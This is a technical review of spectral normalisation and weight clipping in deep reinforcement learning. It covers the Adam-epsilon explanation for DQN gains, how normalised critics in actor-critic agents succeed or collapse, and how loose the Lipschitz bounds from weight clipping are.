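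Real spectral normalisation leaves the biases alone. Gogianu and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, since training can adjust the biases to suit.

With the biases scaled, a normalised network is simply the original network f with its output divided by ρ. (If several layers are normalised, ρ is the product of their norms.) Treating ρ as a constant, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to any weight w:

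(1/ρ) × (slope of the loss at the output f/ρ) × (∂f/∂w).

Unlike the ordinary gradient, this one is multiplied by 1/ρ and uses the slope of the loss at a different prediction. The second change has no simple formula. DQN's usual loss has a constant slope for errors larger than 1, so shrinking the prediction may change the slope a lot or not at all.

Adam turns the gradients into steps. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving aside the corrections for the start of training, it moves the weight by

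η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. If every gradient is divided by ρ, then m becomes m/ρ and √v becomes √v/ρ. Multiplying the top and bottom by ρ gives

η · (m/ρ) / (√v/ρ + ε) = η · m / (√v + ρε).

In Adam, dividing the gradients by ρ has the same effect as multiplying ε by ρ. This assumes that ρ changes slowly compared with the running averages, which Gogianu and colleagues confirmed by tracking the norms. It also assumes that ε is outside the square root, as in standard Adam. In the paper's formula, ε is inside the square root, so dividing the gradients by ρ would have the same effect as multiplying ε by ρ².

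The DQN agent used ε = 0.0003125, far above Adam's usual default of 10⁻⁸. The table shows the step size, as a fraction of the learning rate, for weights whose gradients hold steady at a given size:

| Gradient | ε = 0.0003125 | ε multiplied by ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Weights with large gradients move almost as before, but those with small gradients slow down by about two-thirds. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, both would take nearly full steps even if ε were multiplied by 10. If this explanation is right, an agent with a very small ε should gain little from the gradient scaling.

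The norms tend to grow during training, so the effective ε grows too. Adam then behaves more like gradient descent with momentum, which moves each weight in proportion to its average gradient. Optimisers for supervised learning often do the reverse, starting with a high damping constant and lowering it as their estimates of the loss surface improve. Gogianu and colleagues suggest that in bootstrapped learning these estimates are poor and do not improve, so it helps to rely on them less.

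Two other results fit this account. In a sweep of about 14,000 MinAtar agents with different learning rates, values of ε and network sizes, normalisation greatly widened the range of settings that worked. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that two other value-based agents can benefit from an ε 100 times larger than usual, though that study did not involve spectral normalisation and calls the finding somewhat perplexing.

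### Three substitutes for normalisation

If the explanation is correct, changing the updates directly should give the same gain without limiting the weights. Gogianu and colleagues built three substitutes, each of which computes ρ from the layers that spectral normalisation would have constrained.

| Substitute | What it does | What it isolates | Result on MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivOut | Divides the network's output by ρ | The overall change of scale, including its effect on the loss | Matched normalisation, and failed where normalisation failed |
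| DivGrad | Divides the gradients by ρ | The smaller gradients, with the network's output unchanged | Matched or beat normalisation |
| MulEps | Multiplies Adam's ε by ρ | The way Adam responds to smaller gradients | Matched or beat normalisation |

DivOut tests the approximation about biases. It behaved like spectral normalisation on average and for individual choices of layers, so the derivation describes the real method well.

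The main evidence comes from DivGrad and MulEps, which recovered most or all of the gain without changing the function that a given set of weights computes or limiting how steep that function can become. They also worked when ρ was the product of the norms of all the hidden layers, whereas DivOut and spectral normalisation of those same layers failed to train. The smaller output probably caused these failures, since DivGrad and MulEps also make the updates smaller but do not shrink the output.

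The paper is the source to follow for MulEps, because the conference slides by Gogianu and colleagues list the factor as 1/ρ, which would shrink ε as the norms grow instead of increasing it.

The explanation has gaps. The substitutes worked on MinAtar with four fairly small networks, but results on full Atari games could differ. The weak result with RMSProp is harder to explain, because RMSProp also divides by a running average of squared gradients plus a constant, so smaller gradients should affect it in much the same way. Gogianu and colleagues left this question to future work.

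The explanation doesn't hold for GANs either. When Rosca applied DivGrad and MulEps to GAN training, neither matched the performance of spectral normalisation. GAN researchers normalise every layer of the discriminator, which limits the slope of the whole function, and the limit itself seems to matter in GANs.

### Higher reward without lower sensitivity

MulEps can raise an agent's reward as much as spectral normalisation does without limiting the network's slope. A rise in reward after normalising a layer is therefore not evidence that the agent has become less sensitive to changes in its input.

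In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with spectral normalisation in some of its layers, then retrained it without the normalisation. They tested both versions on the game Phoenix while randomly changing the brightness, saturation and hue of each frame by 10 percent.

| | Normal frames | Altered colours | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spectral normalisation | 330,000 | 212,000 | 64 percent |
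| Without it | 296,000 | 187,000 | 63 percent |

The normalised agent scored higher than the unnormalised one on both normal and altered frames, but both lost a little over a third of their score when the frames were altered. Its higher score on altered frames is therefore not evidence of robustness. The test also covered only one game and used random changes, and an attacker would choose more damaging ones. To find out whether normalisation has made an agent less sensitive, a designer has to compare how much each version loses or measure the slopes directly.

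### Results with later value-based agents

Later agents have kept spectral normalisation but moved it to different layers. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, used a larger network with six residual blocks (each a pair of convolutional layers bypassed by a skip connection). They compared no normalisation with normalising the last two blocks and normalising all six, on five Atari games with three seeds each. Normalising all six did slightly better than normalising two. Normalisation helped most at the start of training, when normalised agents made their first progress much sooner in slow games such as Breakout and Tennis.

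Clark and colleagues made the same choice. Their agent adds six improvements to Rainbow, including spectral normalisation in all the convolutional residual layers. On 60 Atari games, its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) is 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow. Most of this gain comes from other changes, especially the larger network. On Phoenix, the only game for which they give exact figures, removing spectral normalisation lowered the score by about 10 percent, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

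Both teams got poor results when they normalised the final linear layers. Clark and colleagues called their results "dramatically worse", though they tried this on only one game. These results seem to contradict the advice to normalise the layer with the most weights, since linear layers hold 2.5 million of the 2.9 million weights in Clark and colleagues' network.

The conflict may come from how these agents explore. Both use noisy linear layers, which add noise of a learned size to their weights so that the agent tries different actions. Schmidt and Schmied suspect that normalisation interferes with this noise. Gogianu and colleagues used ordinary linear layers in their DQN and C51 agents, so their advice may still hold for similar networks. No one has separated the effect of the noise from that of the layer's position.

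Neither team tested DivGrad or MulEps, so it is unknown whether the optimisation explanation holds for the newer agents. Both teams trained with Adam, so newer optimisers are also untested. Clark and colleagues set ε to about 0.00002, a sixteenth of the value in the 2021 DQN experiments. Multiplying a smaller ε by the same ρ would usually change Adam's steps less, which might be one reason for the modest gain.

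There is little recent evidence on value networks in other kinds of agent. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that, in an agent that learns by imitating demonstrations, spectral normalisation seemed to help the discriminator but made no noticeable difference to the value network. This was an informal observation, without a statistical test.

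Other kinds of normalisation have become strong alternatives. When Clark and colleagues added layer normalisation to their agent, its interquartile mean on five games rose from 7.7 to 8.2. Gogianu and colleagues had found that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread over a batch of data, lowered performance. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its effect depends heavily on where the mean and spread come from. The study used PQN, a value-based agent that learns from many games in parallel without a replay buffer. Batch normalisation did badly throughout training when it used running averages from earlier batches, but with statistics from the current batch it reached an interquartile mean of 4.59 on 26 Atari games, against 4.14 for layer normalisation. Batch and layer normalisation were level when the agent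 used a different loss.

Recent work also gives reason to doubt that spectral normalisation is enough to prevent plasticity loss. The 2021 results were encouraging, because normalised MinAtar agents were still improving after 15 million steps, when the baseline had levelled off, and normalised C51 agents kept a wider variety of features in their last hidden layer. But Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) point out in *SingularClip* that capping the largest singular value lets the smallest ones shrink without limit. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.001) satisfies a cap of 1, but a gradient along its second coordinate reaches the earlier layers at a thousandth of its size. If a new task depends on that coordinate, the network learns it slowly.

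In an image classification test, networks that started with fewer large singular values took longer to learn. Kastner and colleagues therefore propose periodically resetting every singular value to within a set range during training. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the range was 1/4 to 4. Each reset needs a full singular value decomposition of every layer, but resets are only occasional.

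For a plain DQN or C51 network trained with Adam, the layer before the output is still the best one to try first. In a residual network with noisy linear layers, the convolutional layers inside the blocks are the safer choice. In either case, the comparison should include an unnormalised agent with several larger values of ε. Changing ε takes one line of code and no extra computation, and if it raises reward as much as normalisation does, there is no need to normalise any layer for that purpose.

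## Using spectral normalisation in actor-critic agents

In an actor-critic agent, the critic's slope determines how the actor's weights change, so a very large or erratic slope can ruin the actor's training. In 2021 Bjorck and colleagues used spectral normalisation to control the slope and trained much larger networks than such agents normally used. Later results with spectral normalisation range from clear gains to an agent that learned nothing.

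### How the critic's slope trains the actor

Most of the experiments below use one of three related agents. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) has an actor that outputs one action for each state. TD3 adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two predictions to counter overestimation. SAC (soft actor-critic) also usually has two critics, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its training objective includes a bonus for varied actions. All three train the actor in the same way.

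Let π(s) be the action that the actor outputs in state s. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's prediction Q(s, π(s)). By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is

(slope of Q along the action) × (change in the action per unit change in the weight).

If the action has several coordinates, the gradient is the sum of one such product for each.

Suppose the action is the thrust of an engine, and the critic predicts that 0.01 more thrust would raise the value by 0.03, a slope of 3. If raising one of the actor's weights by 1 would raise the thrust by 0.5, the gradient for that weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A critic with a slope of 3,000 at the same point would give a gradient of 1,500, even if both critics assigned the highest value to the same thrust.

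A deep critic can easily reach slopes of that size. For example, eight layers that each triple the signal give a slope of 3⁸, or about 6,600.

Adam partly compensates for a steep critic, because a critic that is always ten times steeper barely changes the size of Adam's steps. Sudden gradient spikes can still cause large changes. With Adam's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, a single gradient 100 times the normal size moves a weight about as far as 30 ordinary updates would. The spike also raises the running average of squared gradients, so later steps shrink to about a third of normal and take a few thousand updates to recover.

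### How a Lipschitz bound caps the gradient

If the critic has a Lipschitz bound of L over states and actions together, the same bound holds when only the action changes, so the critic's slope along the action never exceeds L. With L = 5, the gradient in the thrust example could not exceed 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, however many layers the critic had.

The cap limits the size of the slope, not its direction. A ReLU critic with L = 1 can have a slope of +1 at one state and −1 at a neighbouring state, which pushes the actor to change its action in opposite directions in nearly identical situations. Sharp turns in direction are common in practice. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured the direction of the action slope in trained, unconstrained TD3 critics. It turned by more than 90 degrees between consecutive steps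 18 percent of the time in Lunar Lander and 9 percent of the time in Walker, a simulated walking robot.

The cap on the critic's Lipschitz constant, L, also limits what the critic can represent. Actors usually output numbers between −1 and 1, so two one-dimensional actions are at most 2 apart. With L = 1, the critic's predictions for the best and worst actions in a state can differ by at most 2. If the worst action causes a crash that lowers the return by 100, the critic needs an L of at least 50.

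### The 2021 experiments with large networks

Before 2021, most actor-critic agents used small networks, and a natural explanation was that larger ones would overfit the limited data. Bjorck and colleagues tested this explanation on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots and mechanical puzzles. The agents received only images as input and trained for 500,000 steps, with ten random seeds per task. The main agent was DrQ, a version of SAC that trains on randomly shifted copies of its images.

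The standard actor and critic each had two hidden layers. The larger design used transformer-style blocks without attention, each with layer normalisation, two linear layers with a ReLU between them, and a skip connection. Including the first and last layers, the large critic had eight linear layers and the large actor had four. Without spectral normalisation, this design often did worse than the small networks, sometimes catastrophically. Increasing plain networks from two hidden layers to four improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

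Bjorck and colleagues tested on cartpole swing-up whether overfitting explained the large network's poor performance. If it did, the larger critic should have fitted its stored data better than the small one. Over five runs, the two critics' losses on the replay buffer started at about the same level, and then the larger critic's rose sharply. Its gradients also grew during training, and the actor's gradients showed large spikes. The largest singular value in the second layer grew greatly too. This is good evidence of instability, but it comes from a single task, which they chose because the large network failed there.

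Bjorck and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to every linear layer except the first and last, in both the actor and the critic. Gradients stayed steady, and the large design beat its unnormalised version on every task except walker walk, where it was narrowly behind. It also outscored the small standard networks on all 15 tasks, with a mean of 782 out of 1,000 compared with their 641.

That gain of 141 points depends heavily on the baseline. Bjorck and colleagues reran DrQ and got lower scores than the ones its creators gave them, which average 752. Against the creators' scores, the gain is only about 30 points, though the large normalised networks still score higher on 13 of 15 tasks. The creators used fewer seeds in some cases, so the true gain is uncertain.

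The difference between large networks with and without normalisation is far clearer. It is also very large in a second experiment, which used a DDPG agent on five of the tasks, again with ten seeds:

| Task | Small networks | Large networks | Large networks, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole sparse | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
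| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Spectral normalisation fixed the poor performance of the large networks on all five tasks. With it, they clearly outperformed the small networks only on walker walk and hopper stand. The difference on reacher easy was within the margin of error, and the small networks were already scoring near the maximum on the other two tasks.

Bjorck and colleagues always normalised both networks, so their results do not show that the critic alone caused the instability. They also did not try the substitutes for spectral normalisation that Gogianu and colleagues had used with DQN, so part of the benefit could come from changes in the size of the updates. Still, the steady gradients are what we would expect from the argument about slopes.

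### Results with small critics

Later studies mostly used small critics with two hidden layers, and the benefit became less reliable. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) built 64 versions of SAC by combining three kinds of remedy. These make the critic's predictions more cautious, constrain the network, or restore plasticity, for example by periodically resetting all the weights. They trained each version with ten seeds on seven DeepMind Control tasks and seven MetaWorld robot-arm tasks. The agents received measurements such as joint angles instead of images. The versions with spectral normalisation applied it only to the critic's last hidden layer.

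Nauman and colleagues compared three network constraints: spectral normalisation, layer normalisation and weight decay. Spectral normalisation did best on MetaWorld. On DeepMind Control it helped moderately, but layer normalisation did better. They judged spectral normalisation the more robust choice across both benchmarks because layer normalisation did very poorly on MetaWorld. Spectral normalisation also reduced the critic's overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose.

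The benefit of spectral normalisation depended heavily on how many updates the agent made per environment step. On MetaWorld, it ranked low at 2 updates per step and close to the top at 16. Gradients on MetaWorld at 16 updates were orders of magnitude larger than on DeepMind Control, so spectral normalisation helped most where gradients were largest, as the exploding-gradient account predicts. Two tasks with a simulated dog were an exception. Gradients exploded on these tasks even at 2 updates per step, but layer normalisation was essential, and Nauman and colleagues found that it contained the explosion better than spectral normalisation did.

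A critic can also become more accurate without making the agent better. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1 percent of its usual number of weights and kept the critics at full size. The small actors explored less and collected worse data, and the critics underestimated the values. Mastikhina and colleagues then tried five ways of regularising the critics, including spectral normalisation of the second hidden layer, with ten seeds each. Many of these reduced the underestimation, but they did little to raise the reward. Using the mean or maximum of the two critics' predictions instead of the lower one worked much better. The agent was too cautious, and limiting a layer's norm does not address that directly.

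### Results with trainable activations

Spectral normalisation did help in a study where the activations themselves could become steep. Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, replaced ReLU with rational activations, which divide one polynomial by another and learn the coefficients during training. In a SAC critic trained on the MetaWorld task Sweep, the denominator shrank to 1 and left

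3.86x³ + 123x² − 375x − 1114.

This activation has a slope of about 3,200 at x = 10, and the slope keeps growing with x. The activation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and normalising the weights cannot give the critic one.

Surdej and colleagues first corrected the activation by adding to the denominator a term that grows faster than the numerator, so the output falls back towards zero for large inputs. They then applied spectral normalisation to the weight matrices of both the actor and the critic. They ran tests on 15 DeepMind Control and 15 MetaWorld tasks, with five seeds and ten updates per step.

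With normalised weights, the constrained activations beat both ReLU and the original rational activations on both sets of tasks. With periodic weight resets as well, this combination was the best on MetaWorld and close to the best on DeepMind Control. Surdej and colleagues also tried normalising the outputs of the activations instead of the weights, but this slowed or stopped learning.

### Which critic layer to normalise in a multi-agent game

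Among these studies, only *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2022) compares layers directly. It uses MAPPO, which trains a team of agents with one shared critic. The critic predicts the value of a state, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. The actor's update does not use the critic's gradient, so a steep critic cannot pass exploding gradients to the actor, but the critic's errors can still distort the actor's updates.

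The critic had three layers of 64 units. Mehta and colleagues normalised all three layers, only the middle one, or only the last one, and compared each version with an unnormalised critic over four seeds. The main tests were three hard battles from the video game StarCraft II. The team received 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and lost 10 for each team member killed and 200 for defeat.

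On two maps with open ground, all three versions won more often than the unnormalised agent, and normalising only the last layer worked best. On the third map, which has narrow passages, both versions that normalised the last layer did worse than the unnormalised agent, while the other version, which normalised the middle layer, learned faster. In a simpler warehouse task, this version learned slightly faster than the unnormalised agent and reached about the same final level.

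Mehta and colleagues attribute the poor result to abrupt changes in the true value function. In a narrow passage, a slight difference in health can decide the battle, and a smooth critic cannot follow the resulting jump in value. This explanation fits the critic with all layers normalised. It is less convincing for the critic with only the last layer normalised, because its first two layers could still have become as steep as necessary.

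Mehta and colleagues rescaled the returns for the two agents that normalised the last layer, but not for the other two, so some of the gain on the open maps could come from the rescaling. This does not affect the comparison between normalising the middle layer and using no normalisation. In the map with narrow passages, the unnormalised critic's gradients exploded, while normalising the middle layer kept them steady. On one of the open maps, the gradients were steady with and without normalisation, yet the normalised agent did better, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to smaller updates.

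### A normalised critic that collapsed

Lee and colleagues report the worst result. They wanted robots to move without jerking, and compared several ways of smoothing a TD3 critic. The average returns were:

| Critic | Lunar Lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 228 | 4,834 |
| Spectral normalisation | −970 | 14 |
| Gradient penalty, best strength for each task | 203 | 5,012 |
| Their own method, PAVE | 264 | 5,563 |

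The agent with the normalised critic had an action-oscillation score of 0.00 on both tasks, compared with 1.81 and 1.99 for the unconstrained agent. Given its low returns, this score means that the actor had settled on almost the same action everywhere, rather than that it had learned smooth control.

Lee and colleagues' theory explains why a flat critic can mislead an actor even when it ranks the actions almost correctly. Take a state s and an action a that are single numbers, and suppose the critic predicts

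Msa − μa²/2.

M is how fast the critic's slope along the action changes with the state, and μ is how sharply its prediction curves around its peak. The best action is at this peak, a = (M/μ)s, which is 0.5 when M = 0.5, μ = 1 and s = 1. Dividing both M and μ by 1,000 makes the critic much flatter but doesn't change the best action.

Adding a small error of 0.01a to the prediction moves the peak to (Ms + 0.01)/μ. The best action, previously 0.5 in both critics, becomes 0.51 in the original critic and 10.5 in the flat one, where the actor pushes its output to the end of the allowed range. A tightly limited critic is likely to have larger errors than this because it cannot fit its targets.

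The measurements partly support this account. In Lunar Lander, the largest value of M that Lee and colleagues found was 990 for the unconstrained critic and 0.1 for the normalised one. They say that normalisation also suppressed the curvature, but their table shows only how often the critic curved downwards in every action direction, not how strongly. That share rose slightly, from 35 to 40 percent.

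The paper tests only one version of spectral normalisation and does not report which layers it covered. The gradient penalty results are more informative because they cover several strengths. On Walker, the weakest settings kept the return at about 5,000. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the return to 4,142, and another tenfold increase lowered it to 484. Limiting the critic's slope is therefore harmless up to a point, after which it greatly reduces the return, and the normalised critic was probably well past that point. PAVE avoids this by penalising changes between similar states in the critic's slope with respect to the action, while preserving the curvature around the critic's peak.

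### What separates success from collapse

The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show which difference was decisive. Researchers have directly tested some of the likely factors, but not two of the most plausible ones.

| Factor | What the studies tested | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers constrained | Mehta and colleagues compared all, middle and last | Whether the pattern holds when the actor follows the critic's slope |
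| Network size | Bjorck and colleagues compared large networks with and without normalisation | Whether small critics gain less because their gradients are steadier |
| Updates per step | Nauman and colleagues compared 2 and 16 | Whether larger gradients explain the greater benefit at 16 |
| Activation | Surdej and colleagues compared ReLU and two rational activations | Whether the activation contributed to the 2026 collapse |
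| Output scale relative to the returns | None varied it on its own | Whether a mismatch caused the collapse |
| Layer normalisation | None compared normalised critics with and without it | Whether it keeps deep normalised critics trainable |

Output scale is the best candidate explanation for the collapse. Lee and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.1. If they normalised all three layers of a critic with two hidden layers, L would be about 1.1², or 1.2. Lunar Lander's actions have two coordinates, so two actions are at most 2√2 (about 2.8) apart. The critic's predictions for the best and worst action in a state could then differ by at most about 3.4, while returns in this task are in the hundreds.

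The other studies are consistent with this explanation. Bjorck and colleagues left the output layer unnormalised, as did Nauman and colleagues and Mastikhina and colleagues, who normalised a single hidden layer. Mehta and colleagues did normalise the output layer, but they also rescaled the returns, and their agents learned on two of three maps. A direct test would be to change only the output scale of a critic that collapses.

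SiLU itself is an unlikely culprit, since the unconstrained agent used it too and learned well.

Layer normalisation could explain why Bjorck and colleagues were able to apply spectral normalisation to six layers of their critic without trouble. Spectral normalisation shrinks most signals a little at every layer, but in their blocks layer normalisation restores the signal to a standard size before each pair of linear layers, and the skip connection carries the original signal past them. However, they also found that spectral normalisation helped plain networks with four hidden layers on most tasks, so layer normalisation is not necessary at that depth. Nauman and colleagues never used two network constraints together, so they did not test spectral normalisation with layer normalisation.

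### Recognising a critic that is too tightly constrained

A low return does not reveal whether the critic is too steep or too flat, and the remedies are opposite. Four measurements can tell them apart:

| Measurement | Critic too steep | Critic too flat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on stored data | Rises during training | Stays high and fairly level |
| Gradient reaching the actor | Grows and spikes | Stays close to zero |
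| Predicted values | Often far above the actual returns | Cover a much narrower range than the actual returns |
| Actions | Change abruptly between similar states | Hardly depend on the state |

The first two signs of a steep critic come from the cartpole experiment. Constant actions, one sign of a flat critic, come from Lee and colleagues' collapsed agent. The other signs of a flat critic follow from the arithmetic of the bound, and no study has tested them as diagnostics.

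The most direct way to check whether a normalised critic still distinguishes between actions is to measure how much its predictions vary with the action. A few lines of code can feed it a range of actions for each of several hundred stored states and record the gap between the highest and lowest prediction in each state. If the gap is smaller than the critic's typical prediction error, the actor is mostly following noise. A small gap can be correct in states where the action makes little difference, so the gaps should be compared with those of an unnormalised critic trained for the same time.

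If the critic is too flat, spectral normalisation should first be removed from its output layer. The critic can then reach whatever scale the returns require while the hidden layers stay normalised, but it no longer has a fixed bound.

A designer who needs the bound can keep it by multiplying the critic's output by a constant (at least 50 in the crash example) or dividing all rewards by that constant. In SAC, dividing the rewards also makes the bonus for varied actions relatively larger, unless the agent tunes the bonus's weight automatically.

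If leaving the output layer unnormalised is not enough, the next step is to normalise only the last hidden layer, as Nauman and colleagues did. Small critics with few updates per step may need no normalisation, so it makes sense to check the gradients of an unnormalised agent first. If they explode, layer normalisation and projecting the weights back to a fixed norm after each update are worth trying alongside spectral normalisation.

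## How to apply weight clipping and what it fixes

Weight clipping is simpler than spectral normalisation because it limits each weight separately and doesn't require estimating a norm. Its main use in reinforcement learning is to stop weights from growing during long training runs. The best evidence for it comes from agents that collapse without it. It also gives the network a Lipschitz bound, but the bound is far too loose to protect against disturbed inputs.

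### The procedure

By default, PyTorch draws the starting weights and biases of a linear layer uniformly from the interval between −s and s, where s = 1/√n and n is the number of inputs to each unit. Elsayed and colleagues let the optimiser take its usual step and then reset every weight and bias w in the layer:

w ← min(κs, max(−κs, w)).

The setting κ is the ratio of the permitted interval's width to the starting interval's width. A layer with 256 inputs has s = 1/16, so κ = 3 keeps every weight between −0.1875 and 0.1875. In a convolutional layer, n is the number of input channels times the area of the kernel. With 64 channels and a 3×3 kernel, n = 576 and s = 1/24.

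Clipping overwrites the stored weight, so if the gradient later changes direction, the weight moves away from the limit as soon as the optimiser's running average of the gradient changes sign. Target networks need no special handling, because a copy or running average of clipped weights also lies inside the clipping interval.

Code that loops over all of a network's parameters may clip some that it shouldn't. The scale parameters of layer normalisation start at 1, so a limit of 0.1875 would cut them to less than a fifth of their starting size at the first update. The loop should skip them.

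### Clipping compared with other limits

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, but weights can still grow without limit through many small updates in the same direction. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and L2 Init, a variant of it, pulls each weight towards its own starting value.

The table shows what one update with each method does to two weights that both started at 0.02. The two pulls have a strength of 1 percent, and the clipping limit is 0.1875.

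| Method | Weight of 0.10 | Weight of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay | 0.099 | 0.2475 |
| L2 Init | 0.0992 | 0.2477 |
| Weight clipping | 0.10 | 0.1875 |

Unlike methods that pull on every weight, weight clipping leaves small weights unchanged and stops large ones from growing past a set limit. Elsayed and colleagues argue that this pull erodes useful weights, which the network then has to learn again.

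The experiments tested this on streams of images that a classifier saw one at a time, with 20 runs per method. Two of the three tests reshuffled the labels every 2,500 images, so the network could keep its features and only had to learn which new labels they matched. The methods that pull on the weights held their accuracy steady from task to task, while only clipping kept improving. The third test scrambled the pixels every 5,000 images, which made the old features useless. Almost every method except the two unmodified optimisers held its accuracy. This pattern fits the argument, though the experiments involved no reward or bootstrapping.

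### Choosing κ

The best value of κ varies a lot between tasks. The last row of the table comes from *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Elsayed and colleagues. PPO is an actor-critic method, and MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots.

| Experiment | Values tried | Best |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on MuJoCo robots | 1, 3, 5 | 3, or 5 for Ant |
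| DQN and Rainbow on Atari | 1, 5 | 1 |
| Image streams, Adam | 1 to 5 | 1 or 3 |
| Image streams, plain gradient descent | 1 to 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Image classifier trained in two stages | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 10 |
| PPO critic on physics puzzles | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 and 4, about level |

For PPO, 2 or 3 is a sensible first choice. There is less evidence to guide the choice for DQN, because Elsayed and colleagues tested no values between 1 and 5.

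The clipping value was chosen for the largest area under the reward curve, which gives clipping an advantage over a baseline with no comparable setting to tune. Picking the best of three values inflates the result only slightly by chance when each has 30 runs, as on MuJoCo, but could inflate it more with five runs, as on Atari.

### Networks that do not start from a uniform distribution

Many reinforcement learning libraries draw their initial weights from non-uniform distributions, for which Elsayed and colleagues give no rule. A reasonable extension is to match the standard deviation. Uniform weights between −s and s have a standard deviation of s/√3, so weights with a standard deviation of d correspond to s = √3 · d.

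The choice of rule for s matters for PPO. Elsayed and colleagues used the implementation in CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning code, which normally initialises weights as orthogonal matrices scaled by √2. In a 64×64 layer, those weights have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The uniform rule gives s = 1/8 = 0.125, so the first clipping step would change about half the weights with κ = 1 and about 3 percent with κ = 3. Matching the standard deviation instead gives s = 0.31, and κ = 1 then changes about 8 percent. Because the same κ gives different limits under the two rules, anyone replicating the work has to state which rule they used.

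Output layers need a separate choice of s because designers often initialise their weights very small. CleanRL scales the actor's output layer by 0.01 instead of √2, which gives its weights a standard deviation of 0.00125. Setting s to match that spread, with κ = 3, would limit each weight to about 0.0065. The layer's inputs come from 64 tanh units, whose outputs never exceed 1 in size, so the actor's mean action could never exceed about 0.42, even if the task needed an action of 1. For this layer, 1/√n is a better choice of s.

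Clipping also limits the values that a critic with tanh hidden units can predict. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, s = 1/8 and κ = 3, no prediction can exceed 64 × 0.375 + 0.375, or about 24. But a simulated humanoid that earns 5 points per step has a value of about 500 at γ = 0.99. CleanRL's PPO avoids this problem by rescaling rewards. An agent that trains on raw rewards would need a wider clipping interval in the critic's last layer, or no clipping there.

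### How loose the Lipschitz bound is

Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs whose weights never exceed c in size, and an input change of length 1. The sizes of the change's coordinates add up to at most √n, so each output moves by at most c√n. The m outputs together move by at most c√n · √m. Substituting c = κ/√n gives

σ(W) ≤ κ√m.

For a 256×256 layer with κ = 3, the bound on the spectral norm is 3 × 16 = 48, which the layer reaches when all its weights equal 0.1875. At the start of training, the norm is only about 2/√3, or 1.15, by random matrix theory, so clipping allows it to grow about 42-fold. If every weight reached a limit but the signs were random, the norm would be only about 6, because reaching 48 also requires each row of signs to be identical or exactly opposite to every other row.

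Multiplying the layers' bounds together gives a bound for the whole network that is too loose to be useful as protection. CleanRL's policy network for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, has two hidden layers of 64 units and six outputs. With κ = 3, L = 24 × 24 × 7.35, or about 4,200. The bound therefore allows a disturbance of 0.01 in the observation to move the action by up to 42, although useful actions lie between −1 and 1.

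To guarantee a norm of at most 1 in the 256×256 layer, clipping must keep every weight within ±1/256, a sixteenth of the starting range. A layer of random weights that small would have a norm of about 0.07, so the network would lose most of the signal.

Elsayed and colleagues prove that a clipped network has a finite Lipschitz constant when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values. Their formula also gives 48 for the 256×256 layer. Weight decay offers no such guarantee, but spectral normalisation of every layer gives a much tighter bound when the norms are accurate, despite their claim that no other regularisation method offers this guarantee.

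### Whether clipping limits each update

Elsayed and colleagues also claim, as a corollary, that any update changes a clipped network's output by a bounded amount, but their proof has a gap. They join the weights and the input into one vector and apply the Lipschitz constant to changes in that vector, while the theorem covers only changes in the input with the weights fixed. A valid bound would be valuable for PPO, which is designed to keep each new policy close to the last.

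A network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, shows the difference. Clipping w to between −1 and 1 keeps the Lipschitz constant at most 1. If an update moves w from 0 to 1, then by the corollary's argument the output should change by at most 1, but at x = 100 it changes by 100. Since x can be arbitrarily large, no fixed limit on the change holds.

Bounded inputs do repair the conclusion, with a different constant. If x never exceeds B in size, the output changes by at most B times the change in w. With several layers, the effect of changing one weight also depends on the weights that multiply it in other layers, and clipping limits those too. (The last line of the proof also omits κ: a weight can move by up to 2κs in one update, and the formula allows only 2s.)

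The repaired bound is still too large to keep a policy stable. In the tanh critic above, predictions stay between about −24 and 24 for any input, so one update can change a prediction by at most 49. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not use the corollary, and write that clipping controls the scale of the parameters but does not bound gradients or changes in the function.

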